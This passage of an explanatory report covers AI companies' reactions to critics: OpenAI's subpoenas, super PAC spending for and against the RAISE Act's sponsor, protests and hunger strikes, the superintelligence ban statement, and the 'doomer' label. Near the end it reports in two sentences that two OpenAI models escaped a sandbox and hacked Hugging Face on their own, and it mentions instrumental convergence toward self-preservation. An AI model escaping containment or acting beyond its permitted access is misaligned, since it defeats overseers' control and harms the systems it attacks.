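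Taking part in the lawsuit cannot explain OpenAI's choice of targets, because Encode is the only target known to have done so. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and Page joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena her soon.

Hostility to OpenAI's work doesn't explain well which nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed either. PauseAI, MIRI and Stop AI demand far more of the company than SB 53 does, yet none of them is among the seven. The only halt advocate among the seven is the Future of Life Institute, which was also the group with a documented link to Musk.

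Nearly all the targets had campaigned against the restructuring. They had more leverage in the autumn of 2025 than most critics of AI companies do, because the two attorneys general were listening to objections. It was riskier for OpenAI to ignore a respected charitable foundation's letter to either attorney general than a protest outside its office. Johnston suspected that the company wanted either to identify its opponents' allies or to overwhelm the groups with paperwork during the "critical weeks" before the decision.

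The pattern has gaps. The seven groups are only those that had reported being subpoenaed by 20 October, and OpenAI may have subpoenaed others. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving a subpoena. Stop AI also opposed the restructuring.

A larger difficulty is that the pattern also fits OpenAI's explanation. If the company sincerely believed that Musk was organising opposition to the restructuring, it would have looked for links to him among the people who opposed it, and Kwon said OpenAI chose its targets this way. The list of targets therefore cannot show whether OpenAI was honestly suspicious or trying to intimidate its critics.

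OpenAI's requests are better evidence. It asked about donations from Musk, as anyone looking for his money would, and even thezvi, who condemned the subpoenas as a whole, found no fault with that request. But OpenAI also asked for every other donor, for all discussion of its governance and, in the cases of Encode and LASST, for their work on legislation. Those requests would have exposed the critics' sources and strategy whether or not Musk was involved. They suggest that OpenAI was interested in the groups' political work as well as their leverage over the restructuring.

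Lee's more innocent explanation was that OpenAI had hired habitually aggressive lawyers and had not supervised them closely. This is plausible for August but harder to maintain after October, when Kwon knew about the complaints and called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation".

The dispute also took time that the critics would rather have spent on the restructuring. Bell called it "a bit of a distraction technique". Eight days before the attorneys general let OpenAI's plan proceed, she complained that the public had got "a story about the subpoenas" when the real story was who would control OpenAI's charitable assets.

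## Political spending against supporters of AI regulation (2025 and 2026)

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political network called Leading the Future in August 2025, the same month OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project. The network set out to elect candidates who favour light regulation of AI and to defeat those who hindered the industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. A rival network backed by Anthropic then spent even more to support him.

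### Leading the Future

A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it acts independently of the candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of such spending to a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Citizens United v. FEC*. "Dark money" groups also spend on elections, but they do not disclose their donors.

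Leading the Future's main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. The split by party lets the network tell different voters different things. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

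The network wants a single set of federal rules that overrides state AI laws. Jesse Hunt, a strategist who works with the network, argued that differing state rules threaten America's lead in AI (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*).

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but the main super PAC's filings show only about $50 million for that period. Outsiders cannot check how much of the difference went to the nonprofit. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on FEC records, reports that the super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races by late 2026. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

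Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

### Company money and personal money

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists mostly individuals as donors to Leading the Future, though news reports often describe it as funded by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic gave company money to a nonprofit and attached a condition to the donation.

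| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Personal | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public First Action, a nonprofit, which may not use it to influence elections |
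| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Personal | $1 million | Public First, the rival super PAC network |

Meta used company money to set up its own super PACs. In August 2025 it announced one for state elections in California, and in September another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. Both were to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. Reform critics had been most successful at the state level, where legislatures were then passing the laws those critics wanted.

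OpenAI has denied any part in Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not direct the network or "have visibility into their operations".

A month earlier, however, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, had told a reporter by text that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had paid for anything, and no filing contradicts them. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI".

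The claim that OpenAI is distant from the network is weaker than the claim about money. OpenAI acknowledges that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up the network, though it says he is no longer involved. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither organisation denied this when asked.

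### The RAISE Act and the advertisements against Bores

The RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. An early version would have fined companies up to $30 million and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and removed a requirement for outside audits, which he said the industry refused to accept. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill at the end of 2025. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

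These duties resemble those in California's SB 53. Leading the Future opposed Bores despite the concession on audits. On 17 November 2025, when he was running for Congress in Manhattan, the group's heads accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's advantage in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and raised this to at least $10 million three weeks later.

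The best-known ads were about Bores's former job at Palantir, not about AI. Palantir is a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. According to one ad, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". According to another, he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for the agency. In an overwhelmingly Democratic district, this was more damaging than accusing him of regulating OpenAI.

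Bores called the claims false and defamatory in a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that his time at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but that he denied working on it. Bores said he left because of the contract, although the controversy over it had begun well before he left. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had himself given money to the network behind the ads. Vlasto replied that the donation had gone to the network's Republican arm, not to the one attacking Bores.

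Think Big kept advertising until the June primary. In another ad, shown during a televised debate, it claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

### How Bores used the attack

Bores campaigned on the network's opposition to him. CNBC (2025) reported that he asked for donations from people who "don't want Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". He also sarcastically thanked the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI, and by June he was calling its spending "a credential". His allies ran an ad in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the super PAC designed to destroy him.

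His supporters also spent more than his attackers. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the groups favouring AI safety rules spent a total of $19 million for him. Stan estimates that Public First alone spent about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyses FEC data, puts combined spending by Leading the Future and Public First at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million.

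Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent (City & State, 2026). Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told both groups of AI donors in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. Calvin was not neutral, and millions of dollars in supportive ads could also explain Bores's rise. But it is just as hard to attribute his defeat to the Leading the Future network, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

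Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that legislators who push AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets. Bores feared that other politicians would get that message, and wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. The signal did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Republican who won a Utah state senate primary the same day while denouncing AI super PACs and promising to keep working on AI legislation.

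### Anthropic's donations to Public First Action

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The nonprofit's allied super PACs, one for each party, back candidates who favour AI safeguards. Besides Bores, the beneficiaries included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, who had opposed an attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws.

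In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI was advancing faster than policy, that the federal government had no framework for it, and that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that it wanted transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and no federal override of state laws unless Congress passed something stronger.

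In February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend the money to back candidates. Only later, when announcing the second donation, did Anthropic (2026) state that neither donation could be used to influence an election. Public First Action therefore cannot spend Anthropic's $40 million on campaigns, but if that money covers its policy work, it can put more of its other donations into them.

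Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, treats Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders as parts of the same "influence operation". It objects that a few very rich companies and people are drowning out everyone else, whichever rules they prefer. Rogelberg also objects that different rules in every state would suit Anthropic commercially, while a slow Congress would suit its opponents.

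Anthropic had anticipated the charge of self-interest. In February it said that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so they would not hold back small competitors. This is a reasonable answer about start-ups, but it does not address Anthropic's large rivals, who might find the same rules more burdensome because they have done less to prepare for them. Anthropic gave better evidence of sincerity in July, when it called for governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, a power that could badly hurt its own business. None of this answers Campaign Legal Center's complaint, which does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

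### Whom Leading the Future opposed

The network spent most of its money supporting candidates. According to Citation Needed's figures, it spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Bores, a legislator whose law lets companies continue building AI if they publish their safety plans and report incidents. Vlasto nevertheless accused him of appeasing "doomer supporters".

Lasher also supported the RAISE Act, as well as a moratorium on building data centres, but the network did not attack him. The moratorium would not stop companies from training models in their existing data centres, but it is closer to a halt than anything in Bores's law. The network had little reason to attack both frontrunners in a race one of them was going to win, and Bores had led the fight for the law. According to Bores, the network's founders had said openly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

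The FEC records do not show any of the money being spent against people seeking a halt. This is partly because PauseAI, MIRI and Stop AI are campaign groups, while super PACs support or oppose candidates. Build American AI could have campaigned against these groups without disclosing its donors. Still, the choice of Bores as a target is consistent with the previous year's subpoenas, which also went mainly to critics who had some chance of changing what the companies were legally allowed to do.

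### Pressure from OpenAI's staff

Some OpenAI employees also criticized the network. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with it, and the statement of 1 June followed. Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had said that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

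*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with this reversal. The claim is plausible because they had criticised the first donation and Brockman acknowledged their discomfort. But the network had expected the second payment by the end of March, so it was already late when the May meeting took place. Brockman had also said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. The change cost OpenAI nothing because the donations did not come from company money.

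Some employees donated their own money to supporters of regulation. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, according to Inc. (2026), and in July a group of them promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation.

The staff may have had more effect on OpenAI's lobbying. Transformer reports that they were disappointed by the company's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that Encode was lobbying for. The staff's criticism came before this concession, though others were also pressing for it.

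Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, after it had passed. Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, despite having spent millions of dollars opposing the law's sponsor. Its candidates also fared poorly. Its largest general election expenditure was $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". She lost in November. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

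## Protests, hunger strikes and calls to prohibit superintelligence (2025 and 2026)

OpenAI's subpoenas and Leading the Future's advertisements mostly targeted people who could affect the law. Advocates of a halt had less influence over the law. In 2025 and 2026 some of them held hunger strikes outside the companies' offices, chained doors shut, marched, or collected signatures for a ban. The companies reacted most visibly to trespass and threats, but we can infer little about what executives think of a demand to stop from their companies' calls to the police.

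### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* (2025) reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

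That day Reichstadter gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and said he would fast until Amodei agreed. Nearly two weeks later he was still living on water, vitamins and electrolytes, and Anthropic had not publicly responded. Agreeing to the first two demands would have ended Anthropic's business as it then existed, but the third required only an answer. Amodei may have found the question awkward because he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Or he may have thought that meeting one hunger striker would encourage others to risk their health.

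Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a similar hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter, and Denys Sheremet fasted with him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, while Sheremet carried on. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. This condition avoids Sundar Pichai's 2023 objection that a pause would mean little if competitors kept going.

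At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. He replied, "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The campaign group Stop The AI Race (2026) pointed out that support for such a pause had been the main request of the September 2025 protest at DeepMind.

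It is still a weak example of a company acting on criticism. Hassabis was answering a journalist's hypothetical question, and he said he had always dreamed of collaboration between companies. He made no commitment, and DeepMind gave nothing up. Trazzi complained that chief executives' expectations were no substitute for commitments.

On 21 March 2026 Stop The AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that the organisers wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Trazzi, who spoke for the group, thought such a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it. The wording matters, because if each company promises to pause only after the others have paused, none has to pause first. They would all have to pause together if each promised to do so once the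 others had made the same promise, but someone would need to set a date and check that they had stopped.

In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi announced another march for 11 July, this time to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and expected about 200 people from 13 groups. The condition now included China as well as the other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then called for a globally coordinated way to pause. This was closer to what the marchers wanted than anything Hassabis had offered.

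### Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement about breaking the law. Its co-founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, had both been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911 to have them removed. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports that police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the officers cited them.

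A jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse during a riot, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). In December 2025, authorities booked Reichstadter into the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest.

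These cases are poor evidence that OpenAI wanted to suppress the demand for a ban. Almost any business would call the police about a chained door, whatever the protesters believed, and the district attorney, not OpenAI, prosecuted Kaufmyn. The police also offered the protesters a place a few feet away to deliver the same message. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode was different because it sought records of lawful political work.

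In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with Steve Kerr, coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team. Stop AI said the man who served it was its public defender.

### The November lockdown

On Friday 21 November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving information that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that the company circulated pictures of him and told employees to take off their badges on the way out and avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

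Stop AI identified the man as Kirchner. The group said he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to its money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. It said the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI said it had expelled him, told the police, and taken steps to warn security staff at the major American AI companies. On the Friday morning, its members found his home unlocked and empty. The group said it knew of no specific threat, but Goldman reports that callers told police he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". He was still missing the following April.

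PauseAI US responded by emphasising its distance from Stop AI. It said its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and that it checks protest signs for anything that might suggest violence, even a picture of blood. It also has a volunteer make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

OpenAI again responded with security measures, which were proportionate to what the company had been told. Its employees had good reason to be frightened. Neither the lockdown nor Stop AI's warning to the companies is relevant to whether superintelligence should be banned.

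### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A month before the lockdown, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, as O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025). The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it.

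More than 700 people had signed the statement by its release on 22 October 2025. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed.

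Unlike the institute's 2023 pause letter, the new statement let companies build better models as long as these fell short of superintelligence, but it set no end date for the prohibition. It did name conditions for lifting the prohibition, as Evan Hubinger had said anyone calling for a pause should. Those conditions are still vague, because nobody has specified how many scientists make a broad consensus or how the public would show its support.

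Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of its aim, but a company could not build superintelligence until such measures were in place. TIME noted that Altman had called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", so for OpenAI the proposal was a demand to give up its stated purpose.

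Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were stuck in a race and felt an "irresistible pressure to keep going". He hoped to stigmatise the race enough that the American government would step in.

The institute later counted the signatures from each company in *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025):

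| Company | Current staff who signed | Anyone in the leadership? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | No |
| OpenAI | 4 | No |
| Meta | None | No |
| xAI | None | No |

Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, did not sign this time. Neither did Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, although all three had signed the extinction statement. One chief executive of an AI developer did sign, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

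The few employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their employers' goals. Only one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, was on the list when it was released. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, expected more to follow because he thought many people already agreed but did not feel free to say so. It is not possible to tell from fifteen signatures across three companies how many others privately agreed.

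Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* describes a public warning in which OpenAI called for global safety standards, testing before release and international cooperation. OpenAI did not present this as a reply to the statement, and its proposals would have allowed development to continue.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was safe and controllable. Tegmark went further, claiming in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This number probably comes from the finding, reported by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent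 of the race, including anyone with no opinion. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had made the case for a ban at greater length that September, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments must stop anyone from building it. Soares also spoke at the March 2026 protest outside the companies' offices. A few weeks later, people looking for someone to blame for an attack on Altman's home brought up Yudkowsky, Soares and their warnings.

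### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at the headquarters. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to name other AI chief executives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) adds that he faced a state charge of attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

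Someone fired a gun at Sam Altman's home within three days of the firebombing there. The authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*.

Altman initially linked the attack to journalism. *The New Yorker* had just published a long investigation in which many former colleagues said they distrusted him. Hours after the firebombing, he wrote on his blog about "an incendiary article" and said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Mother Jones' *After the attack on Sam Altman's home, will AI CEOs go on the offensive* (2026) called the implied link unsubstantiated. Altman later said that "incendiary" was "a bad word choice", according to The Verge.

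OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) quotes the CEO as writing in his post that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". An OpenAI spokesperson condemned violence against anyone, regardless of which AI company they worked for or which "side of the debate they belong to".

Others in technology and government were more willing to blame halt advocates. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the suspect a PauseAI member and described the attack as the predictable result of an ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, made a more careful argument. She singled out Yudkowsky and told Goldman that talk of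 imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody called for violence.

PauseAI denied that the suspect had been a member in any meaningful sense. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had never held a role, attended an event or joined a campaign. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, which was normal when banning someone, but stopped once the group realised investigators might need them.

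Stop AI said the suspect had joined its online forum months before the attack and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI and PauseAI both argued that peaceful campaigns give frightened people an alternative to violence. PauseAI thought that without such campaigns there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

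The groups' accounts are self-interested but specific enough for investigators to check, and Tan's claim of membership needs more support than presence on a public server. Weiss-Blatt's argument is harder to dismiss, because the document allegedly found on the suspect did mention extinction. But her argument also applies to people she did not name, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed a similar warning in 2023. If the warning is dangerous, the companies share responsibility for spreading it.

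Anger at AI also had sources other than fear of extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it wrong to blame the safety movement for the attacks on Altman's home. But he said that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that the movement had to work to prevent this.

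## Executives' use of "doomer" and claims about who pays the critics (2023 to mid-2026)

When a White House adviser blamed "doomers" after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, people in the AI industry had been using the word for about three years. It first meant people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. By 2026, people in and around the industry also applied it to supporters of modest safety laws and to the predictions of rival chief executives. Some also claimed that a few rich donors paid for the warnings, or that large AI companies profited from them.

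### Whom the label covered

The press picked up the word "doomer" in 2023. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which argues against sorting opinions into two camps, cites a June Atlantic article called "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" and a November TechCrunch article about "doomers" and "decels", people who want to slow AI down.

Also in June, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in Paris it was "just preposterous" to think that people would build a superintelligence by accident and lose control of it before they noticed. The headline of Kahn's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (2023) applied the adjective to the people, though LeCun had applied it to the scenario. While still at Meta, he also called the people "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

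The label soon covered both calls to halt AI development and calls to license it, which would let companies go on building AI once they had permission. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* describes two criticisms from late 2023. LeCun accused Max Tegmark, who wanted a halt and whose institute had published the pause letter, of risking "catastrophe" by potentially impeding AI progress. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

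In August 2025 David Sacks, speaking as President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was also a venture capitalist but did not run an AI company. Later that year Leading the Future used "doomer" against Alex Bores's supporters, although Bores's bill regulated AI companies without stopping them.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the frontier companies but is not one of them. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he said that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He named nobody, but TechSpot thought he was referring partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Huang had said he disagreed with Amodei about "almost everything". At the end of April, he blamed chief executives with a "God complex" for predicting huge job losses. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with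 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) notes that he paraphrased Amodei's forecast without naming him. Amodei, whose company buys Nvidia's chips, was neither an outside critic nor an advocate of halting development.

A week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called "the doomers" an extreme with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He also said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had "consequences". Altman applied the word "doomer" to himself in September 2026, saying "I don't want to go too doomer here" and then adding that things had "gone quite well so far" (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*).

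### A high estimate of the risk

Even as a plain description, "doomer" is imprecise, because there is no agreed probability of catastrophe above which someone counts as one. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton has said between 10 and 50 percent. It also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, so a 10 percent threshold would make most of them doomers.

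Such surveys also have critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer an earlier survey that also asked about extinction. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. He may be right that asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible. If researchers who share his view tend to decline these surveys, the results will also overstate how worried the field is.

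In a January 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun did give reasons for thinking the risk was low. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, since the smartest people are rarely in charge and orangutans, which are not social, have no use for dominance. He said people would set AI systems' goals and improve their safeguards gradually. If someone built a dangerous system anyway, he expected better ones to defeat it: "it's my good AI against your bad AI." When TIME objected that police and armies rely on a monopoly of force, which freely available AI would remove, he replied that plenty of Americans already own powerful weapons.

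His argument about dominance misses one of the main reasons for concern. Many safety researchers worry about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, so a system could seek power without enjoying it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence.

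LeCun's confidence also rested on expectations that have held up badly. In Paris he predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but they still rely on them. He also trusted people not to give great power to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in "sandboxes" (isolated test environments). The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of a sandbox. This was far from a superintelligence taking over, but the precaution he was counting on had failed.

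Sacks offered four reasons for his claim that the doomers were wrong, which Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, set out:

- The leading models had similar abilities, and no single one was racing ahead.
- Open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost.
- Start-ups would build specialised products on top of general models, so no single AI would capture all the value.
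- Models still needed people to prompt them and check their work, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

The competition Sacks described is evidence against the scenario in which one AI suddenly outruns all the others. It is less reassuring to someone like Tegmark, who thinks competition drives companies to take risks. Sacks's point about human supervision described the models of 2025, but it was out of date within a year, when models reportedly hacked Hugging Face on their own.

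### Harm to investment, careers and mental health

In January, Huang mainly complained that pessimism does damage. He said that when "90%" of the messaging was about the end of the world, it scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He gave no source for the figure. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objected that he did not explain how more spending would make anyone safer. Investors also showed little sign of being frightened, since Nvidia, which depends on that investment, was making unprecedented profits.

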